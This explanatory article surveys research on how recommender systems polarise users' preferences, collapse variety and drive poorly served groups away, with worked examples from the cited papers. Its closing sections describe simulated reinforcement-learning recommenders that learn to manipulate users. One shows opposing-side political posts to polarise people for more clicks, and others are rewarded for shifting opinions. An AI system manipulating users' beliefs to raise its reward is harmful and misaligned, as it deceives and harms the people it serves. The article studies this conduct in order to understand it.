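# How Recommender Systems Can Polarise Preferences and Drive Groups of Users Away

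## How a recommender shapes the data it learns from

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Streaming services use these systems to order films, shops to suggest products, and social networks to fill a feed. The first ones helped people through a "deluge" of articles, songs and videos arriving by email list, according to *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

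A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to recommend, given what it knows about a user. The policy acts on an environment, which consists of the users who are present, their preferences, and the available content. A recommender learns its policy from records of what users did, which depends on what earlier versions of the policy showed them. This feedback loop can make preferences more extreme or less varied. It can also lead a group that the system serves badly to leave, and the system then stops getting the data from which it might have learned to serve that group better.

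### One turn of the cycle

*TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle of recommending and retraining at Tubi, a video streaming service. Tubi logs what each viewer watches and for how long, which row of the screen the title came from, and what the viewer types into the search box. A model uses this log to score roughly 100,000 titles by how likely the viewer is to watch each one next, and the highest-scoring titles go to the top. The viewer watches something or nothing, and the log grows. In live use, Tubi retrains the model every day on recent logs, and the new version ranks the next day's titles.

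Other platforms leave little time between the steps. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, continually trains its live-stream advertising system on users' reactions as they arrive and periodically copies the updated model to its servers, according to *TAGR* (2026). The system serves more than 400 million people a day.

Recommender systems mostly infer what people like from what they do. On the short-video platform that *RECAP* (2026) describes, a view counts as a success if it lasts longer than seven seconds or reaches the end of the clip, and anything less counts against the video. X (2026), formerly Twitter, distinguishes more kinds of behaviour in its published feed code. A model predicts the probability of fifteen reactions to each post, including a like, a reply, a block and a report. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks and reports, and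 adds up the results. The Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* in January 2026 that the code then available appeared to leave out the size of the weights.

All this data comes from people reacting to what the system selected for them. A title that yesterday's model ranked low had little chance of being watched, so today's log holds little evidence that anyone wanted it. Salle and colleagues list this bias as a limitation of their labels. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) add that recommendations can also change users' beliefs and preferences. They distinguish the "filter bubble", the narrowing of what the system shows, from the "echo chamber", the reinforcement of a user's interests by repeated exposure.

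### Writing down a taste

To describe how a user's tastes change, researchers commonly represent them as a preference vector, a list of numbers describing what the user likes. Each item gets a vector of the same length, and the match between the two vectors is the user's affinity for the item. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) compute affinity in the standard way, as an inner product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

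Suppose the first number stands for comedy and the second for politics, and a user has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A satirical news show at (0.6, 0.8) gives an affinity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A sitcom that avoids politics, at (0.8, −0.6), gives 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A humourless drama at (−1, 0) gives −0.8, a clear dislike. All these vectors have length one, so affinity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between user and item.

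The system has to infer the user's vector, (0.8, 0.6), from the user's reactions. If the vectors of the satire and the sitcom are known and the recorded reactions to them are 0.96 and 0.28, the system can solve two equations for the two unknowns. With noisy reactions and many more dimensions, it runs a regression instead. If nobody has described the items, a method called matrix factorisation infers the vectors of users and items together from many people's reactions. X's code uses the same geometry to find posts from accounts a user does not follow.

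These estimation methods treat the user's vector as fixed while data is collected. Dean and Morgenstern instead model it as moving towards recommended items the user likes and away from those the user dislikes, a tendency called biased assimilation.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the next situation. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the choice made in it. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) models recommendation at Pinterest this way.

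The state is the information the system has at a given moment: a vector for the user's interests, the latest recommended items and the user's response to each. The action is the next item to recommend, chosen from hundreds of millions. The reward is a number computed from the user's response, with weights for responses such as saving or hiding the item. The transition is the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. Here, the newest item and response replace the oldest in the record. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy assigns an action to each state, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, over the session.

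The sum matters because the best next item may not start the best sequence. Suppose one video gives a reward of 1, after which the user closes the app, while another gives 0.6 and leads to two more videos that give 0.6 each. With γ = 0.9, the second path has a total reward of 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63, but a system that maximises only the immediate reward picks the first video. Ben Ayed and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy on the longer sum. In a live test, the policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 per cent.

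Their process keeps the user fixed within a session and ends when the user exits, so the session ends the same way whether the user returns an hour later or never. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) point out that a deployed recommender changes who its users are and how they interact with it. They therefore let the rewards r_π and transitions P_π depend on the policy π. But they hold the distribution of starting states fixed, so the model includes a change in who arrives only if someone builds it into the transitions.

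### What counts as harm to preferences

Polarisation here means the movement of a population's preferences towards a few opposed extremes. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) sets out the economists Esteban and Ray's idea that polarisation requires both distance between groups and similarity among the people within each group.

According to *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024), opinion researchers typically measure polarisation with either the variance or a bimodality coefficient. Each captures only part of it. If four users start at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 on some axis of taste, and each neighbouring pair moves together, to −0.75 and 0.75, the users form two tighter groups, but the variance falls from 0.625 to 0.5625. The bimodality coefficient detects the two groups, but it depends only on the shape of the distribution, so groups at −0.1 and 0.1 score the same as groups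 at −1 and 1. It is therefore better for a study of recommenders to report the distance between clusters and the spread within them separately.

Dean and Morgenstern use the term "mode collapse" for a more local loss, in which users with similar tastes converge on the same available item and the differences between them vanish. For example, suppose users are spread evenly around a clock face, with one item at each hour. If every user drifts to the nearest item, the population still covers the whole dial and has not split into two opposing groups, but the variety between one hour and the next is gone. The overall variance stays at exactly 1, because every user's vector still has length one and the average is still the centre. Detecting the collapse requires measuring the spread within each neighbourhood.

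Researchers can't observe preference vectors directly, so many studies measure consumption instead. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) measure how concentrated a person's consumption is with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the person consumes a set of items equally often and approaches 1 when one item accounts for nearly all of their consumption. They measure the similarity between two users with the Jaccard index, the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one has consumed. They simulated two years of shopping and music listening with monthly retraining, varying the probability that a user picks from the recommended list. Individual consumption grew steadily more concentrated at every setting.

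The narrowing also occurred when the probability was set to zero, so that simulated users ignored the recommendations. In that setting, it must come from the assumed behaviour of the users, who draw 40 per cent of the options they consider from their own past favourites. Comparing the settings shows the recommender's own contribution more clearly. On the Amazon shopping data, with three of the eight algorithms, the average overlap between users more than doubled from no reliance on recommendations to full reliance. On the music data, it rose by 15 per cent at most.

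Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the platform. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) mentions changes in people's activities and the discovery of a new genre as ordinary causes of drift that a deployed model has to adapt to. A change in a preference vector therefore doesn't prove harm. Showing harm requires comparing the change with how similar people's tastes would have moved under a different policy.

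Affective polarisation is a different phenomenon, which *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) defines as increased dislike of members of the opposing political group. The paper cites research suggesting that a widening ideological divide may drive it. A preference vector describes attitudes to items, so it can miss affective polarisation entirely. For example, two people may come to think worse of each other while still watching the same programmes as before.

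### What counts as exclusion

Exclusion happens when a subgroup leaves because the system serves it badly, or shrinks for the same reason to newcomers who soon leave. Poor service and reduced use can come before exclusion, and each needs its own measure.

Engineers commonly measure how well a system serves people by its hit rate, which is how often the item a person went on to choose was near the top of the system's list. In Salle and colleagues' offline test, the title a viewer watched next was among the model's first eight suggestions 58 per cent of the time. A related score, NDCG, gives more credit the higher the item ranked. Total viewing time measures use, and was the main outcome in Tubi's live tests. Retention, the share of users who stay from one period to the next, measures departure. None of these measures can replace another, because a person can be poorly served but stay for lack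 of an alternative, or watch less because of a new job.

The hit rate also misses people who find nothing worth watching, because it needs a chosen item to compare against. Salle and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their search data, where they ignore searches that end without a viewing.

An average can rise because poorly served users leave. If the hit rate is 0.6 for 900 users and 0.2 for another 100, the average is 0.56. It rises to about 0.58 if half of the smaller group leaves, and to 0.6 if all of it leaves, although service has improved for nobody. When half of the smaller group leaves, overall retention is still 95 per cent, while retention within that group is 50 per cent. Counting the group's members can also hide the loss. If half of them leave each month and 50 newcomers join, the group stays at 100 even though hardly anyone remains in it for long. To see the loss, the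 platform has to calculate retention separately for each group, which requires it to know or guess who belongs to which.

### How the assumption of fixed users hides both

Dean and colleagues distinguish a viewer's internal state, which includes preferences and the decision whether to take part, from the viewer's outputs, such as clicks. They argue that the standard architectures treat preferences as fixed and so leave out the recommender's effect on them.

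Their toy model of boredom illustrates this consequence. A viewer's watch time equals the video's quality times the viewer's attention span, and after each video the attention span becomes half its old value plus that video's quality. If the attention span starts at 2 and every video has quality 0.5, the first video gets a watch time of 1, the second 0.75 and the third 0.625, with later watch times falling towards 0.5. A system that observes only watch times and assumes the viewer doesn't change will wrongly revise its estimate of the videos' quality or the viewer's taste. The same mistake makes the system's recommendations look better than they were when a recommendation strengthens the taste it appeals to, because the system counts the increased affinity as a better match.

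Departures are even harder to see in the data, because users who have left no longer generate any. Research designs can also leave them out. Barlacchi and colleagues kept only people active in at least three months of every year, which was sensible because their simulation needs continuous histories. They also gave each simulated user exactly as many purchases or plays per day as the real person had made. Simulated users therefore cannot use the service less or quit, however bad the recommendations are. This means the simulation can show a loss of variety but not the exclusion of users.

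### Predictions that change their own target

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's history of the subject, *Performative Prediction* (2023), traces the general problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after people have heard it.

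Repeated retraining can bring a recommender to a point where its predictions match the behaviour they influence. Suppose the chance of a viewer watching a video is 0.3 plus half the chance the system predicts, because a higher prediction earns the video a better place on the screen. A prediction of 0.3 then produces a viewing rate of 0.45. After retraining, the system predicts 0.45 and the rate rises to 0.525. Further rounds bring both numbers towards 0.6, where they agree and retraining changes nothing. The prediction is then accurate, but half of the 0.6 is due to the video's placement.

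Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning and named it in *Performative Prediction*. Their opening example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They extend the idea from a single forecast and its outcome to a whole model and the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a platform can therefore predict well either by learning what people want or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

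In its basic form, the framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This is a strong assumption for a recommender, because bringing back last year's policy does not restore last year's tastes or bring back the users who have left.

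## How repeated recommendations change preferences

Dean and Morgenstern model biased assimilation with a rule for how each recommendation changes a user's preferences. The user has a preference vector p, the recommended item has a vector q, and a is the user's affinity for the item. After the user watches the item, the model adds η × a × q to p and rescales the result to length one. The step size η represents how impressionable the user is. If a is positive, p moves towards q; if a is negative, p moves towards −q, the exact opposite of the item; and if a is zero, p does not change.

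### One item, shown again and again

Suppose the system keeps recommending the same item. Each showing multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles to q alone. Rescaling shrinks both parts equally, so their ratio changes only through that factor. The squared ratio of the unrelated part to the part along q equals 1/a² − 1, which gives a formula for the affinity after t showings:

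1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1)

The exponent −2t comes from Dean and Morgenstern's proof. Their proposition has −t, which is a misprint.

With a step size of 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.5, the right-hand side begins at 3 and falls to about 0.45 after ten showings and 0.07 after twenty. The affinity therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 and then 0.97. A user who starts at −0.5 instead falls to about −0.83 and then −0.97. A nearly indifferent user, starting at 0.1, takes longer but reaches 0.56 after twenty showings and 0.98 after forty. Dean and Morgenstern also let the step size shrink over time to model users who become harder to influence. These users still converge on the item or its opposite, but no longer exponentially fast.

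This makes good ratings very easy to get. If the rating equals the affinity, a perfect rating is 1. The user who starts at 0.5 falls short by 0.5 at first, then 0.46, then 0.43, and the total shortfall over all future recommendations is only about 4.5. If the system searched harder and started with an item at 0.9, the total would be about 0.6. The harder search gains about four points in total, whether the user receives a hundred recommendations or a million. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall stays below a fixed limit for any item the user likes at all, although the limit is higher for items that start near zero.

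The system can start without information about which items the user likes. Given two items, one that the user likes and one that the user dislikes, it can show either one for a while and switch to the other if the ratings are mostly negative. If the first item was the disliked one, showing it has pushed the user away from it, and the user still likes the other. When ratings are noisy, the expected loss from this procedure grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a recommender has learned a user's tastes.

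### The same content for everyone

The update rule comes from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), a study of political persuasion. In its model, everybody receives the same messages, as they would from a national advertising campaign. Hązła and colleagues prove that if each message points in a random direction, then with probability 1 any two people end up either in full agreement or exactly opposed.

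The proof tracks the angle between two people's vectors. A random message leaves this angle unchanged on average, but while the angle is strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, messages keep moving it up or down. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game played until either the gambler or the house has everything, so the chance that the two people end up opposed equals their starting angle divided by 180. Two people who start 60 degrees apart have a one in three chance of finishing at opposite poles. If opinions start out symmetrically distributed, the two camps are about equal in size. The poles keep moving because new messages keep arriving.

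Nobody has to intend this outcome. In one of their examples, an advertiser ties a new product to a value on which people already differ, and shows the same advertisement five times to 500 simulated people, with a step size of 1. By the formula above, someone who leans slightly towards that value, at 0.1, starts with an affinity of 0.07 for the advertisement and ends at 0.90, while someone at −0.1 ends at −0.90. The campaign splits people over the product and widens their disagreement about the value. Campaigns like this across many topics make opinions on unrelated issues correlate, so that a person's view of electric cars predicts their view of guns.

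Whether polarisation is permanent depends on what the messages contain. In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) study messages that each concern one of several unrelated topics. Suppose every programme is either pure comedy or pure politics. Each comedy multiplies the comedy entry of everyone's vector by 1 + η before rescaling, and each political programme does the same to the politics entry. After equal numbers of both, everyone's tastes are exactly where they started, and a random sequence returns to such ties again and again. Between ties, one topic has usually appeared many more times than the other, and people bunch near the two extremes of opinion about it. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that such messages produce a weaker form of polarisation and that permanent polarisation almost never occurs. They also prove that polarisation is permanent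 in a variant where people react only to whether they like a message, not to how much, provided the messages point in sufficiently varied directions.

Polarisation can arise even without a broadcaster. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hazła, 2025) applies the same rule to people who influence one another in random pairs. Everyone always ends up at one of two opposite poles, possibly all at the same one, unless the group began as separate factions with no correlation between their views. The proof assumes that anyone can influence anyone else, which is not true of a social network, and it does not show how quickly this happens.

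### Different content for each user

A personalised recommender removes the link between users that drives these results. If each user keeps receiving the available item they like best, their preferences converge on it. This is mode collapse, as on the clock face, and whether it is also polarisation depends on the catalogue. If the catalogue has only two items, directly opposite each other, users who start evenly spread around the dial end up split between those two positions.

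A one-sided catalogue can also polarise people. Suppose all the items lie within 90 degrees of each other. Users on the far side dislike everything, so even the item they dislike least pushes them further away, while users on the near side move closer to the items. A more varied catalogue reduces both dangers. Dean and Morgenstern also show that a system can keep a user's preferences nearly constant by recommending a random mix of several items.

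The effect also depends on how the system picks items. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) analyses three simple recommenders on a graph that links readers to the books they own. Half of the books are red and half are blue, and readers differ in their share of red books. In this model, a recommender is polarising for a reader if the probability that the next book they accept is in their majority colour is higher than that colour's current share of their books.

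Take a reader whose shelf is 60 per cent red:

- SimplePPR takes many short random walks from the reader to a book they own, to another owner of that book, and on to one of that person's books. It recommends the book where the most walks end. Red books have a small edge in these counts, and picking the winner turns the small edge into a certainty, so the recommendation is always red.
- SimpleICF picks one of the reader's books at random and recommends the book most similar to it, which has the same colour. The recommendation is red 60 per cent of the time, and the shelf keeps its balance.
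- SimpleSALSA takes a single random walk and recommends whatever book it reaches. If readers' shares of red are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the recommendation is red about 53 per cent of the time, which pulls the reader towards the middle.

These figures assume that the reader accepts red and blue books equally often. Dandekar and colleagues also consider biased readers, who accept a book with a probability equal to its colour's share of their shelf. For such a reader, red's share of accepted books rises to about 69 per cent with SimpleICF and 63 per cent with SimpleSALSA, and both now polarise. SimplePPR polarises whether or not the reader is biased. A recommender that always picks the top-scoring item can therefore polarise consumption without any change in how people respond, while recommenders that sample do so only if the user has some bias.

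### What retraining adds

Jiang and colleagues examine how a recommender's learning affects the speed at which preferences change. In their model, a user has a separate level of interest in each item, which rises or falls each time the item is shown, depending on whether the user clicks. They prove that interest in an item shown endlessly goes to plus or minus infinity if three conditions hold. High interest must tend to rise further and low interest to fall further, by at least some fixed amount on average. Each single change must be bounded, and at levels in between there must always be some chance of moving towards an extreme. Under these conditions, the recommender can change only how fast this happens.

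They simulated 5,000 rounds, each showing the user five items from a catalogue of 100. The better the recommender's predictions, the faster the user's interests changed. They changed fastest under a recommender that knew which items' appeal would grow most quickly, and next fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly. They changed more slowly under two standard learning algorithms, which have to explore to find out what the user likes, and slowest under random choice. Under every recommender but the random one, the user's top interests soon narrowed to the five most reinforced items.

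Random exploration does not reliably slow the change in preferences. Adding a little randomness to the choices of the recommender with exact knowledge sped up the change, because the random choices uncovered items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed it. Continually adding new items to the catalogue was a more dependable remedy, because no item had to be recommended indefinitely. Even then, the two recommenders with perfect knowledge kept showing the same few items.

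In this model, the items are independent, so a click on one horror film reveals nothing about the next. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) objects that this leaves out the central idea of collaborative filtering, which is to learn about one item from reactions to others. The paper studies a recommender based on matrix factorisation. This recommender scores each item using a vector that estimates the user's tastes, recommends high-scoring items more often, and corrects the vector after each reaction.

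Kalimeris and colleagues' key assumption is that a user likes positively scored items slightly more than the system predicts, and negatively scored items slightly less. For an item with a score of 1, the system predicts a 73 per cent chance that the user will like it, but the real chance for a user of medium sensitivity in the model is 85 per cent. If retraining raises the prediction to 85 per cent, the real chance rises to 86 per cent. They prove that predictions match behaviour at only one fixed point, where the system scores every item at zero, and that this point is unstable. From any other start, the user's estimated vector gets longer with every update, as long as the items vary in every dimension of taste.

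The theorem has two weaknesses as a description of real platforms. First, it gives no rate of growth, and later growth may be very slow because the assumed drift fades quickly for items about which the user already has a firm opinion. Second, the model defines the user's true preferences as a small departure from the system's current estimate. If the system wrongly estimates that someone likes westerns, the model assumes that they do. On a real platform, users' behaviour can contradict the estimate, and retraining then corrects it instead of amplifying it.

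The simulations show how a rare kind of content can reach a receptive user. Kalimeris and colleagues gave simulated users an initial leaning towards a type of item that made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the catalogue. The system became increasingly likely to recommend that type, even when it made up only 0.1 per cent, because similar but more common items led to it. Slower updates to the user's vector weakened the effect.

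The researchers also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook with people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25 per cent borderline nudity over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the platform multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. The treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the platform had been showing them more of it than suited them, but weaker evidence that their tastes had changed, because the experiment measured what people saw and did, and lower scores directly reduce what they see.

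### When creators follow their audience

The content on offer changes too, because the people who make it want an audience. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models both changes. Users move towards creators they like and away from those they dislike, while each creator moves towards users who respond well and away from those who respond badly. Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has some minimum chance of reaching every user, all users and creators end up in one tight cluster or two opposite ones from almost any starting point.

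The proof shows that once everybody is in such clusters, they stay there, and that from almost any other state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to the clusters. Since every recommendation has a positive probability, so does the whole sequence, and given unlimited time it will occur. The proof gives very little indication of how long this takes. With 100 users and a minimum chance of 1 per cent for each recommendation, the guaranteed probability of a single step in the sequence is 0.01^100. The proof also needs limits on how fast users and creators move, and a minimum strength for every reaction. But polarisation appeared within 1,000 steps in nearly all of the simulations, even without some of these conditions.

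Some platforms mix random items into the feed for variety, which gives every item a minimum chance of being shown. In this model, such traffic guarantees polarisation in the long run, because it gives different creators overlapping audiences and so pulls them in similar directions. Rewarding varied recommendations fails for the same reason. On data from the film-rating site MovieLens, a stronger reward for variety increased the average distance between creators but also brought them closer to polarisation. Both can happen together because creators split into two balanced, opposite camps are far apart on average.

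Restricting each user to their k best-matching creators helped. The table shows results from simulations with 50 creators and 100 users. Alignment is the average match between two creators, ignoring its sign, so it is 1 when all creators are at one pole or split between two opposite poles.

| Creators available to each user (k) | Alignment between creators | Variety in one user's recommendations |
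|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Fifty creators pointing in random directions would score about 0.27, so the strictest limit preserved essentially all of the variety among creators. It did so by leaving each user with only one kind of content, which is in effect mode collapse. Excluding creators whom the user is likely to dislike also counters polarisation if the cut-off is strict (an affinity of about 0.7), but polarisation was still severe with a cut-off at zero.

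This conflicts with the advice from Jiang and colleagues, who consider continued exploration one of the best protections. They measure how extreme one user's interests become when the content never adapts, whereas Lin and colleagues measure how users and creators align across a whole population. A platform that follows either group's advice could worsen the harm the other group addresses. Lin and colleagues also found less polarisation when they held some user features fixed, as age would be, and suggest this is one reason real platforms look less polarised than the theorem predicts.

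### Do people move away from what they dislike?

Most of these models assume that disliked content repels people. The idea goes back to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Dandekar and colleagues report that people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence, and that later studies reproduced the finding in other settings. Hązła and colleagues cite a more direct test, a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues that had people follow Twitter accounts from the opposing political side. Participants kept their old opinions and often held them more strongly, though the shift was statistically significant only among Republicans.

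Other evidence suggests that encountering opposing information does not usually strengthen people's existing views. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which some people believed a false political claim more firmly after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) they reported that none backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for a similar backlash against unwelcome arguments and evidence in three large survey experiments, and found none even under conditions chosen to favour it. Hązła and colleagues themselves acknowledge research in which contact with conflicting views reduced polarisation.

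Repulsion is therefore a poor general assumption about how people respond to political information, although it may hold for some groups and settings. These studies mostly tested brief exposure to facts and arguments, so they provide less evidence about tastes, such as a liking for horror films, or about the effects of seeing unwanted videos for months.

Some of the models' conclusions depend on repulsion more than others. Without repulsion in Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the user who starts at 0.5 still reaches 0.97 after twenty showings, while the user at −0.5 stays there. A personalised recommender mostly shows people things they like, so removing repulsion has little effect on mode collapse. Repulsion matters much more to the finding that shared content creates two poles. Hązła and colleagues' proof relies on a message and its exact opposite having the same effect on everyone, which requires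 repulsion to be as strong as attraction. For people who influence one another, Alidou and colleagues list the size of the two camps as an open question when attraction and repulsion differ in strength. Lin and colleagues' theorem also requires disliked content to repel users by at least some minimum amount.

Hązła and colleagues also consider the objection that their rule makes direct persuasion impossible, since arguing for something a person dislikes pushes them further away. They answer that much persuasion works indirectly, by presenting the new idea as similar to one the person already accepts. This is plausible for an advertising campaign, but it doesn't explain the experiments in which a plain correction worked.

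### What boredom would change

The basic model leaves out boredom, which limits people's attraction to content they like. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users with highly personalised recommendations soon grow bored of similar content. They note that this is a negative feedback loop, whereas their own model has a positive one.

The appendix to Jiang and colleagues' paper contains a simple way to compare interest that keeps growing with interest that settles. After each showing, interest in an item becomes (1 + k) times its previous value, plus a constant b. If k is positive, interest generally grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k. For example, with k = −0.5 and b = 1, an interest of 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2.

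When users get bored in this way, a system can no longer earn top ratings by repeating any one item they like. It has to find other items and choose when to repeat each one, which requires knowing more about the user's tastes. Rotating several liked items also moves the user's preferences towards a direction between them, which preserves more variety than convergence on a single item.

However, boredom with an item need not extend to its category. A viewer may be tired of one conspiracy video but keener than before to watch another, and a system that rotates through a hundred such videos would satisfy the need for novelty while strengthening the taste for them. Jiang and colleagues' equation applies to categories as well as single items, so the long-term effect depends on the sign of k for the category. If each showing adds 10 per cent to the viewer's interest and boredom removes 15, k is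 −0.05 and the interest settles. If the figures are swapped, k is 0.05 and the interest grows without limit.

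## When a learning system gains by changing its users

Most of the recommenders described so far show whatever scores best now and change users' tastes as a by-product. A system trained on long-run reward can learn to change users because the changed users are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a system makes two recommendations and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A comedy has a 50 per cent chance of a click each time. A conspiracy video has only a 40 per cent chance at first, but seeing it recommended, even without watching it, raises the chance for the next one to 80 per cent. A system that picks the best next item shows two comedies, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click. A system trained to maximise the total shows two conspiracy videos, for an expected 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks. It loses 0.1 of a click in the first step and gains 0.3 in the second. If the second click is discounted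 by a factor γ, the conspiracy videos still give the higher total when 0.3γ is more than 0.1, which means γ is above one third.

If the conspiracy video had started at 60 per cent, both systems would have shown it, and the user would have changed just as much. The initial sacrifice distinguishes drift that benefits the system, and it makes sense only because of its effect on the user.

The system can learn this without any concept of taste. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The high click rate in the second step therefore raises the estimated value of showing a conspiracy video in the first.

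### A simulated recommender that polarises first

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning agent to recommend 30 political posts in a row to a simulated user. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The agent received a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999. Its only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

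There were five users. The "strong left" user had a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The "moderate left" user's chances were 30 per cent for left-wing posts, 25 per cent for centrist ones and 10 per cent for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users had the mirror-image chances, and a centrist user preferred centrist posts.

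Evans and Kasirzadeh built the polarising effect into the simulation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Nothing else changes a user's preferences, including posts from their own side. The centrist's preferences stay fixed, and nobody gets bored or leaves. The rule is loosely based on Bail's Twitter experiment, but the overall evidence for such a backlash is weak.

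With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the run testing centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user posts in proportion to that user's initial tastes. The same phases appeared with four users the agent had not been trained on, and retraining the agent several times produced the same policy.

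The size of the agent's gain is less clear, because Evans and Kasirzadeh plot its reward without giving a figure for the increase. They describe the increase as similar to that of a crude comparison policy, which shows random posts for the first third of the run and then shows only posts from the source with the highest click rate.

In the simulation, tampering could bring about a fifth more clicks from the strong left user. A system that already knew it was facing this user would expect 12 clicks from 30 left-wing posts. If it showed ten right-wing posts first, it would expect only one click from them, but the chance of a click on a left-wing post would rise to about 68 per cent. The remaining twenty posts, all left-wing, would then bring about 13.6 clicks, for a total of 14.6. The trained agent had to use part of the run to find out which user it was facing. The crude policy also polarised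 users a little by accident, since some of its random posts came from the opposing side.

Evans and Kasirzadeh chose basic Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. The proof requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, but the agent's counts leave out the order of the posts and clicks. So although the agent repeatedly converged on tampering, tampering may not have been the best policy available.

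They also use a diagram of causes and effects to make a more general argument. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. This path exists in any system that learns from users' responses and earns reward for later engagement. They conclude that a media recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. But as they acknowledge, the path shows only that a system could learn to tamper. Their conclusion also leaves out the option of estimating shifts in preferences and penalising them. And a system gains nothing by polarising people unless polarised people are easier to satisfy.

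### Rewarding the change itself

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) simulates recommender systems that are deliberately rewarded for shifting users' opinions. Each user's belief is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Content near that belief attracts it, and distant content repels it. Users who keep getting content they don't click on may leave. Sparr tested five policies on 1,000 simulated users, with up to 500 recommendations per user.

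| Policy | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Test first, then repeat the most-clicked category | 61% | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Trained only on clicks on far-left or far-right content | 59% | 18% |
| Trained only on clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The agent trained on extreme clicks moved most users to around −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed users who leaned slightly to one side mildly partisan content, which raised their engagement and so made them easier to influence. It then showed them extreme content. It lost close to half of the users who started in the centre. Sparr sees the lower click rates and greater loss of users as a strong argument against deploying manipulative agents. However, polarising users lowered the click rate by only one percentage point compared with ordinary training, which would hardly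 deter an owner with a political aim.

The agent trained on all clicks is more comparable to Evans and Kasirzadeh's. It gathered users around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the two peaks of the original population, and left fewer people with extreme views. This is probably because the chance of a click in Sparr's simulation depends on the distance between user and content, so an extremist is no easier to please than a moderate, whereas polarised users click more in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation. Whether ordinary training leads to polarisation may depend largely on what is assumed about how users' views affect their clicking, and neither study tests its assumption on real people.

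### What platforms have published

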